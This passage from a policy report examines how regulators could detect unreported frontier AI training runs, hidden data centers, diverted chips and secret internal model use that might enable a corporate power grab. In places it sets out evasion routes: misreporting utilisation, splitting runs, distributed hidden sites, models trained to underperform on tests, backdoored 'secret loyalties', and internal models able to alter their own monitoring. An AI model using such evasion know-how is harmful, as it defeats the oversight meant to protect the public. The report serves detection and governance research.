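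Providers also monitor power draw and network traffic to keep their machines working, and these records can help show whether a customer is training a large model. In a frontier training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. Using data from an academic cluster, researchers built software that identified ten kinds of AI model from such signals with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial clusters are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting a customer to the government. A customer could also disguise a run, though this would probably slow it down. Since providers do not normally look at customers' code or data, they would not know what the customer was training the model to do.

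European regulators might struggle to get these records. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand the records. They suggest that developers could instead volunteer their cloud records as proof of compliance.

These checks help little if the firm is its own cloud provider, because the billing records are then internal accounts kept by people who answer to the same chief executive. Heim and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2024 about close partners such as OpenAI and Microsoft, or Anthropic and Amazon. Both companies in such a pair gain from rapid progress, so they have unusually strong reasons to collude on a false report. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny of these partnerships, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently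 independent of their customers.

### Runs that nobody reports

If a developer doesn't report a training run, the regulator has no figure to check and must first find out that the run exists. It could look for organisations that have enough compute for a reportable run but have reported nothing. Cloud providers could help by carrying out the identity checks on large customers mentioned earlier and by asking what the compute is for. Executive Order 14110 would have required American providers to identify foreign customers, but not domestic ones.

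Only a few customers rent compute on that scale, so providers could investigate each one thoroughly. Heim and colleagues compare this to the checks banks run on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people behind a company. Such checks might expose a developer who rented chips through a front company. They would reveal nothing about a firm that trains on its own chips, because there is no customer to identify. Outsiders would have to find the firm's data centers by other means, such as satellite images or chip sales.

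A regulator could also use a model's performance to estimate how much compute its training probably took. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its training compute rises, and that these errors help predict its scores on standard tests. If a model did much better than expected from its reported compute, the regulator could ask why.

A model's test scores would be a rough guide to how much compute was used to train it. Compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any one of them. A developer can also train or instruct a model to do badly on tests, and from the outside, a real improvement in algorithms looks just like hidden compute. If the developer releases nothing, the regulator has no scores to work from and may not know that there is a model.

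The remaining check is the firm's employees. Engineers on a large run know what the chips are doing, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations. Of the checks Erben and colleagues discuss that a regulator could use today, this one depends least on who owns the chips or whether the model is on sale. But it gets weaker as AI takes over the research, because fewer people could notice an unreported run. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read. These chips could catch both understated and unreported runs, but the technology is not ready and would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world.

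### When a developer could give notice

The AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. The word "knows" is open to interpretation, because a developer's estimate of the total compute becomes more certain over many months. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer could give notice. They stress that the timings are approximate and vary between developers.

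| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows | Uncertainty about the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it will have, a rough idea of the model's design and size | Very high |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The design, the approximate number of parameters, the amount of training data | Substantial |
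| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A design tested on smaller models, and estimates based on the results | Some; methods may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips assigned to it | Low |
| Start of training | First day | Initial measurements of actual use | Low, and falling as the run proceeds |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | The final amount | Almost none |

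Erben and colleagues favour having the developer give notice when it commits its resources. By then it can reliably estimate how much compute it will use but has not yet used most of it. They also want the developer to send more details when training ends, and again when the model is final.

Even so, the notice could arrive after training has started. If a firm commits its chips one week before training and then takes the full two weeks allowed for notice, the Commission learns of the run a week after it starts. By then, the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would have performed 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

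A regulator worried about a power grab might prefer to be notified at the planning stage. The estimate would be poor, but a false alarm would do little harm, and the regulator could gain several months. Early notice would help less against a firm that already owns a large cluster, since the firm may not need new infrastructure before a run. The firm could also delay its notice at any stage by claiming that it was not yet certain, so Erben and colleagues want the authorities to define "reasonable certainty".

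Early notice would also make later fraud harder. The study recommends that the notice state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned durations, and how the firm arrived at its estimate. Once a firm has filed those figures, it cannot easily claim that the run was much smaller, particularly if the regulator can see the electricity bill.

All this assumes that training has a clear beginning. Some developers may move towards updating a model continuously, so that compute builds up over a long period with no obvious starting point. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a firm should give notice when it commits to a training programme whose compute it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

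### Whether a dangerous model needs a reportable run

So far, the regulator has been looking for a large training run. If a firm could build a dangerous model without one, it could report every large run honestly and still reveal very little.

A better model can take less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for its initial training alone.

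OpenAI managed this by changing how it divided the work between two stages of training. In pre-training, a developer trains a model on huge amounts of text, and in post-training, it refines the model. Until recently, most language models received about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason through problems at length. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

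As an illustration, it compares a budget of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training with one of $20 million and $2 million. At the price assumed earlier, $2 per H100-hour at 40% utilisation, the first budget buys about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the second about 1.6 × 10^25. Both would cross Europe's threshold, but only the larger would cross California's. A change of method could therefore take a model out of the scope of an American law without making it less capable. The budgets are illustrative and are not estimates of what OpenAI used.

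Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included, so GPT-5 does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch also thought post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total for much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. A register of data centers and chips would have shown the growth in total compute, which a threshold for individual training runs could have missed.

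Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires, but nobody knows how quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that the amount falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found yearly reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable. How long a threshold stays useful depends heavily on which estimate is right. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after more than three years at the twofold rate, fifteen months at the sixfold rate, or less than five months at the 400-fold rate.

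A single yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but the paper puts it at perhaps 20-fold for very small models. At the scale of 2023's models, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. The dependence on size is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the largest savings go to developers who already have a lot of compute and are therefore easier to find. But if progress comes in rare leaps, a firm might make the next one privately and gain a large advantage before any regulator has reason to lower the threshold.

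The danger is greater if AI does the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a developer whose chips and human staff stay fixed while its AI improves AI. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model covers only the compute used to run AI researchers, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the acceleration. If such a shortage didn't stop it, a firm could truthfully report run after run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP while its models became far more capable each time.

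One reason to think a dangerous model would still need a large run is that a power grab depends on being far ahead of everyone else, and better algorithms usually spread. Epoch AI expects that any frontier capability will probably be widely available in less than a year. Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, and the International AI Safety Report finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A firm that trained a small model with widely known methods would therefore fall behind rivals who used the same methods with more compute. The exception is a firm that has found a much better method and kept it secret.

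### Ways to keep a run off the books

A firm could also give new abilities to a model it has already reported, for example through reinforcement learning. This can take much less compute than the original training. By one estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning, a lighter form of refinement, at typically less than 1% of the compute for pre-training. European and Californian law both add later training to a model's total, so the model would remain above the threshold. But Erben and colleagues leave open whether an update should require a new notice. Without one, the regulator would not know about the model's new abilities.

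Their own proposal would make small changes even harder to see. To limit paperwork, it would not require a developer to itemise techniques that together used less than 20% of its training compute, unless the authorities asked. For a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that exempts up to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four million times the compute it took to instil the secret loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's largest model.

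In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which can match much of the teacher's performance for far less compute. Erben and colleagues would not count the teacher's own training towards the student's total, and would usually leave out the compute the teacher used to write reusable training material. They note that this second exclusion is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. Distillation is a poor way to gain a decisive capability unnoticed, because somebody must first train a teacher that has it. It is more useful for hiding how widely a firm is using a capability, because the firm can run more copies of a smaller model on the same chips.

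Some accounting rules also leave gaps. If a developer joined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving a total of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They accept that developers could use this to hide compute, but have seen no evidence that it would become common or make training more efficient. They would also exclude failed experiments and count only the computation that goes into the "final deployed model". A firm that never released its model could call the whole run an experiment, unless the law made clear that internal use counts as deployment.

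A firm that rents its chips could split a model's training between two cloud providers so that neither sees a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into several small ones to avoid a report. They suggest that providers track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and that they share limited information with one another. A customer who rents 50,000 chips for two weeks would then attract attention even if the work stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

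### The case against thresholds

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and neither the European nor the American threshold has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, without lowering the threshold for everyone. That works for a model on the market, but if a firm keeps its model secret, the Commission would have to learn about those capabilities before it could act.

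Their answer to the charge of arbitrariness is more useful here. They would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to mark a fixed level of danger, and a standing body of experts would keep adjusting it. For now, they would raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the frontier. This suits the problem of a power grab fairly well, since a firm becomes dangerous by being ahead of the others. However, a firm with much better secret algorithms would find it easier to stay below the threshold.

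Erben and colleagues defend thresholds as the best measure available before a model exists, and even critics see some use for them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that thresholds still work as a first screen but cannot be the whole system. It stresses that thresholds miss the gains a model makes when its user spends more compute on inference.

Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold for developers should exclude inference because it happens "downstream", after the developer has finished. This makes sense when a firm sells its model to others, but when a firm deploys its model internally, the developer is also the user. It could assign ten times as many chips to a model it finished and reported months ago, and get much better work out of it, without changing any figure it had to report.

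## Finding undeclared data centers and unaccounted chips

A firm that leaves a training run out of its reports still needs chips and a building to house them, and outsiders can look for both without the firm's help. They can locate and measure data centers using aerial images and public records, and trace chips from the few companies that make them to the companies that buy them. Both methods work fairly well for the largest sites, but are much less certain to reveal a small site or several small sites working together.

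### From cleared land to a chip count

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, which covered 96 sites in late November 2026. Its researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post rather than an image. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

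From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI distinguishes it by three features that appear together. The chips produce so much heat that the site needs cooling units with fans on top, which stand around the building or on its roof. Diesel generators for backup power stand in rows along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the electricity grid.

Public records provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. Local governments post many of these documents online, although the rules vary by location.

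Satellite images are most useful while a site is under construction, because once the roof is on, little changes on the outside and the chips are out of sight. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) study, compares a developer's announcements with images of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel frame seems to have been only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also suggest how many rows of computers a hall will hold.

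To measure a finished site, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its size and the number of fans. It then makes two calculations:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The equipment overhead accounts for the processors, memory and network alongside the AI chips. If nobody has disclosed which chips the site uses, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

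Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Using several independent sources reduces the risk of such mistakes. Epoch AI had six for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts.

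### One site: Google Omaha

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated on September 3, 2026, describes a site in Nebraska with 237 megawatts of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one H100 chip, a unit that lets Epoch AI add up different kinds of chip, such as Google's own.

The entry dates the first land clearing to November 2021. Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating by April 2024, six months after its roof was complete. A second followed in November 2024 and a third around the end of June 2026. Anyone watching would have known about the site more than two years before it did any computing.

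The evidence on cooling is also good. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used these details to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow through the towers, listed in a permit document, converts to about 212 megawatts.

However, cooling capacity can exceed the computing power in use. The first formula would convert 210.5 megawatts of cooling into at least 175 megawatts of IT power, but the entry lists only 79 megawatts for each building. Spare cooling capacity may explain the difference. Because the permit and the picture agree, they confirm how much heat the towers could remove, but not how much the chips produce.

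The chip count is less certain than the power, because chips differ so much in efficiency. All of Omaha's buildings have the same estimated IT power, including two that Epoch AI expects to open in 2028. But Epoch AI estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first building and 111,000 for the third, and projects about 400,000 for the fifth. The same electricity would then support about ten times as much computing as in 2024. An observer who knew only a site's power could therefore badly underestimate its computing capacity.

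The evidence is weakest on who uses the chips and for what. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner but gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". At 40% utilisation, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about two weeks, but the towers and the permit don't show whether it has.

### How much of the world's compute has an address

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, examines which kinds of AI agreement outsiders could enforce. It reports that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million.

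The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which announced the database in November 2025. The database then covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

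This is rapid progress for a small group working from public sources. Most of the missing compute is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later. But a secret site would be hard to pick out while so many ordinary sites remain unmapped. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

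Ownership records leave a smaller gap. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a specific company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is still worryingly high, because if the chips are about as powerful as H100s, a million of them at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in nine days.

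Knowing who owns chips may also tell an investigator little about who controls them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not to the AI developer using them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some chips counted under one company's name may belong jointly to outside investors or be collateral for its debts. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use, since a manufacturer may record a sale when it delivers chips to the firm that assembles the servers.

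Smuggling shows how many chips can go unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. These chips were diverted despite the American government's efforts to prevent it. A leading American AI firm would not need to smuggle chips, because it can legally buy hundreds of thousands of them and no law requires it to disclose where it puts them.

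Governments could account for more chips than private researchers can by demanding sales records. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. This assumes full cooperation between the two countries, which does not exist. Even with that cooperation, the missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, three times as many as in this report's example cluster.

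### How small a site can outsiders detect?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what outsiders could detect at four sizes of site. The table gives their main findings, with power figures rounded.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from above | Electricity use | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Far above most industrial customers | Good; concealment is difficult but possible |
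| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Obvious to the utility, but similar to some factories and cryptocurrency mines | Good if nobody hides it; uncertain otherwise |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Similar to a large hospital or cold store | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to many mid-sized businesses | Very low |

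The change around 10 megawatts comes from the economics of cooling, because cooling towers only pay for themselves above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller buildings do. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so cooling towers beside it would look unusual for a building that small. A site a tenth that size can use the same chillers as a supermarket.

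Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study, which tested Joshua Clymer's classifier for recognising data centers. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four missed sites are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

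A detection limit of 10 megawatts may be optimistic for a public search. Recognising a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one, and FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites. FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Epoch AI found that Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, which would draw well over 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat.

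Electricity records offer an independent way to find undeclared data centers. A data center draws a heavy, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less power at night. If the utility cooperates, its records can expose a data center that looks like an ordinary warehouse. A site with its own generators would not appear in them.

### What a firm could do with 10,000 chips

Suppose a firm hides 10,000 H100s in one building, about the most that might escape notice. With the same peak speed and 40% utilisation as before, they deliver:

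10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

| Size of run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois | 289 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 4 years |

A firm could therefore cross the European threshold in a month without anyone noticing the building. But a frontier run at the hidden site would take four years, and if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be almost 600 times larger by the time it finished. Lower numerical precision or better algorithms would shorten the run, but a firm that relied on this site alone would probably still fall far behind its rivals.

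The site would be more useful to a firm that had trained its best model openly somewhere else. The firm could copy the model to the hidden chips and modify or run it there. Training a loyalty like the one in Lamerton and Roger's largest model would take about four seconds of the site's capacity. If an expert-level copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, as assumed earlier, the site could run 4,000 copies around the clock. We don't know whether that many copies would be enough for a power grab, but the firm would not need a second frontier training run to try.

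These figures will also get worse for observers, because the detection limit depends on power rather than the number of chips. If Epoch AI's projection for the fifth building at Omaha is right, 10 megawatts of IT power could support about 50,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days instead of 289.

### Disguised buildings and linked sites

A firm that needed more than 10,000 chips could try to disguise a large site by generating its own power to avoid the grid, or by building underground and dampening the vibrations, but removing the heat is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with proposals for enforcing it, adds that satellite pictures show the power lines to such sites, and considers it unlikely that any large data center is now powered through buried lines.

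Putting the chips under the sea would solve the cooling problem but make maintenance much harder. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimated that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable could supply. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug a connector or clean a fibre, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The builders would also need pressure vessels from a shipyard and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay power cables, so observers would have their best chance of detecting the project during construction. Teague and colleagues conclude that underground or disguised industrial sites are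 more likely hiding places.

Splitting the chips among ordinary buildings is a more promising way to hide them. In distributed training, developers train one model across several sites that exchange results over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Together they would have as many chips as a large cluster of 100,000, but each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart suppose the split might add 30% to the cost. If that meant 30% more computing time, the 100-day run in the earlier example would take 130 days.

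Developers can have ordinary reasons to train one model across distant data centers, so linked sites are not suspicious in themselves. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses. More developers may then have to split training runs between sites, which would make such links normal.

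Some researchers think hidden networks of chips would be discovered. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100s in one place would have to register them, so an evader would have to scatter chips in groups within that limit. The paper simulates such networks and recommends a second limit, on the chips' memory, which would force an evader to use five times as many groups and nearly double the cost. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of locations, and MIRI thinks somebody would surely report the network.

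This argument depends on the treaty's 16-chip limit. Without it, a firm could use 20 sites instead of tens of thousands, with a small crew at each. The crews might not know that the sites were connected, or might know and see nothing wrong.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should concentrate on the chips. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each group of 5,000. Chips are also closer to what a regulator cares about. When they wrote, more than 80% of data-center electricity went to uses other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data center would waste most of their time and intrude on sensitive government sites. There are also fewer than 20 factories to watch, since only a few companies can make advanced chips.

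Koopmanschap and Barten similarly find that tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site works in principle no matter how few chips a violation requires, but searching for hidden buildings becomes hopeless as that number falls. They also point to bottlenecks beyond the chip factories. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

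Chip records would be particularly useful against a firm that split its compute among 20 small buildings. Images of the buildings would not show that they were connected, but a manufacturer's records might show that one customer had bought all 100,000 chips. Investigators could then compare the firm's purchases with the capacity of its known sites. If a firm had bought a million H100-equivalents and its known sites could hold only 700,000, it would have to explain where the other 300,000 were.

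Tracking doesn't cover chips already sold, smuggled or resold, so somebody would still have to find those. The comparison is also too imprecise to expose a small diversion. For a firm with a million H100-equivalents, a hidden site with 10,000 would be 1% of the total, much less than the usual error in Epoch AI's estimates. A mandatory register with serial numbers and inspections could be exact, but the firm would have to let inspectors in and report every transfer.

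Scher and Thiergart write about treaties between hostile states, but they concede that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. That seems right for a single site with 100,000 chips, but more doubtful for 20 linked sites or for rented chips, where sales and cloud records would reveal more than photographs.

### How a firm differs from a state

Most research on hidden compute is about evasion by governments. A government can ban flights over a site, classify the paperwork and power the chips from its own reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A private firm can do none of these things, and it depends on outsiders who keep their own records and have their own reasons to talk.

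xAI's Colossus site in Memphis shows how this can work. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, FAS recounts, photographs from an aircraft hired for the purpose showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The local utility had meanwhile published the locations and capacities of two substations serving the site. A state building a secret military data center would hardly have allowed either disclosure.

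But Memphis residents already knew where Colossus was, so they weren't looking for a secret data center, and they had a reason to care about its exhaust fumes. A firm can also choose where to apply for permits. xAI put gas turbines for its next site, Colossus 2, across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's notes quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

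Large sites are also harder to hide than small ones because they are more likely to need outside financing. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that rate, a 150-megawatt site for 100,000 H100s would cost about $4.5 billion, and many firms would have to borrow to pay for it. Lenders who take the chips as collateral would want to know where the chips are. A 10-megawatt site would cost about $300 million, which a leading AI firm could pay from its own funds. It would also fall below the 25-megawatt reporting threshold in S.5054, the Senate's data-center bill.

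*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a data center needs many specialised components besides chips, so the records of the companies that make them could help reveal a hidden one. But AI firms routinely order chillers and transformers, so a supplier would have no reason to report such an order unless a law required it. In the United States, it is not an offence to have a data center that the government doesn't know about.

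A firm with large data centers may have little reason to build a secret one. Unlike a state cheating on a treaty, which must hide its chips because it has promised not to have them, a firm can keep most of its chips in plain view. It can rent more from a cloud provider, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given data center is often secret. It can also add chips to a known site. If the estimate for Google Omaha were too low by a factor of 1.4, the site would hold 80,000 more H100-equivalents than outsiders thought, eight times as many as in the hidden building in the calculation above.

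## Detecting secret use of AI inside a known data center

A firm that wants to use AI secretly can divert part of a data center that everyone knows about. Suppose a firm has one million H100-equivalents, all on a public register, and its chief executive quietly sets aside 5% of them. With the same peak speed and 40% utilisation as before, those 50,000 chips deliver:

5 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

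The diverted chips would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about 58 days. The site would look the same from outside, since the firm would add no buildings or cooling towers, and it would buy no chips. The diverted chips would draw about 70 of the 1,400 megawatts that the firm's chips already use. Renting that much compute would cost about $140 million at the price assumed earlier, but the firm is already paying for these chips, so the secret run would add no new bill.

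The firm could also hide the diversion from an inspector who checked its total compute. It could report that all million chips ran at 38% utilisation, which is the same amount of work as the remaining 950,000 chips do at 40%. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, so 38% would not look odd.

A model trained from scratch on 10^26 FLOP would probably lag behind the frontier. But the chief executive could start from the firm's best model and either train it further or run it as is. If an expert-level copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, as assumed earlier, the diverted chips could run 20,000 copies around the clock, five times as many as the hidden building with 10,000 chips could run.

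People inside the firm would notice the diversion more easily than outsiders. Somebody has to assign the chips, and research teams that are short of compute may ask where 50,000 chips went. Outsiders therefore need access to the firm's records and staff.

### How internal systems differ from released ones

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, describes how a system that a firm uses only internally may differ from one it sells in its safeguards, in who can use it and in what they use it for. Much of this was informed guesswork, since firms disclosed little about their internal systems.

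Developers train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which always comply. A model might therefore refuse to help a customer plan a coup, while an internal version of it would help an executive do so. Firms also have less reason to invest in safeguards for internal models, because no customer will see them fail. Internal models may also have permissions that customers' copies lack, such as the ability to change the firm's code, their own training or the tools that monitor them.

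Access could extend to the whole company, selected teams, a few leaders or, in the extreme case, only the chief executive. Apollo Research notes that restricting access reduces the risk of misuse by ordinary staff but also weakens oversight of the remaining users. A plot is hard to recognise because leaders planning a power grab would restrict access, but so would a firm worried about theft.

Insiders' uses of the system range from answering an employee's questions to replacing entire teams. Replacing teams matters most for a power grab because it gives the leaders a workforce that takes instructions without involving other people.

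In one hypothetical scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the firm's next model. Their early uses may be harmless, but they gradually start using it for their own ends, such as writing propaganda, finding people's psychological weaknesses and planning complex schemes. Unlike most corporate wrongdoing, this might require no human intermediaries and leave no paper trail. The group could eventually develop weapons in secret or take over automated military systems.

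Apollo Research thinks that outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect this accumulation of power, because the firm's progress could come almost entirely from better software. In its example, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and automated research raises this to nine times. A year of normal progress would then take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but the speed only doubles. Tripling the speed would give a 27-fold gain each year, and a year of normal progress would take four months.

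If a firm kept a ninefold improvement to itself, the same 50,000 diverted chips could do after a year what would have taken 450,000 at the start. It is still disputed whether automated research can produce such gains without more compute for experiments.

The evidence that firms use models internally before releasing them is much firmer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, using the time in between partly for safety research. An Anthropic employee said the firm had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

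The cases from 2026 suggest that this remains normal. Anthropic had the unreleased models described earlier. The evaluation group Transluce has negotiated access to at least one "internal-only" model at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The agreement does not specify why OpenAI keeps the model internal or for how long, and an AI firm can have many innocent reasons for doing so.

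Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research in August, which suggests that internal use is also becoming more important. But a firm with something to hide could publish a lower figure or none, and the figure doesn't show how many chips that research uses or who gives Claude its instructions.

### Telling a secret project from ordinary work

An inspector inside a large AI firm could look for signs of a secret project in several kinds of records. Some would be easier for the firm's leaders to change than others.

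| Record | Who holds it | Could executives alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power and network readings | The site's operator; the utility, for the site as a whole | Not the utility's readings; readings from inside the firm's own buildings, yes |
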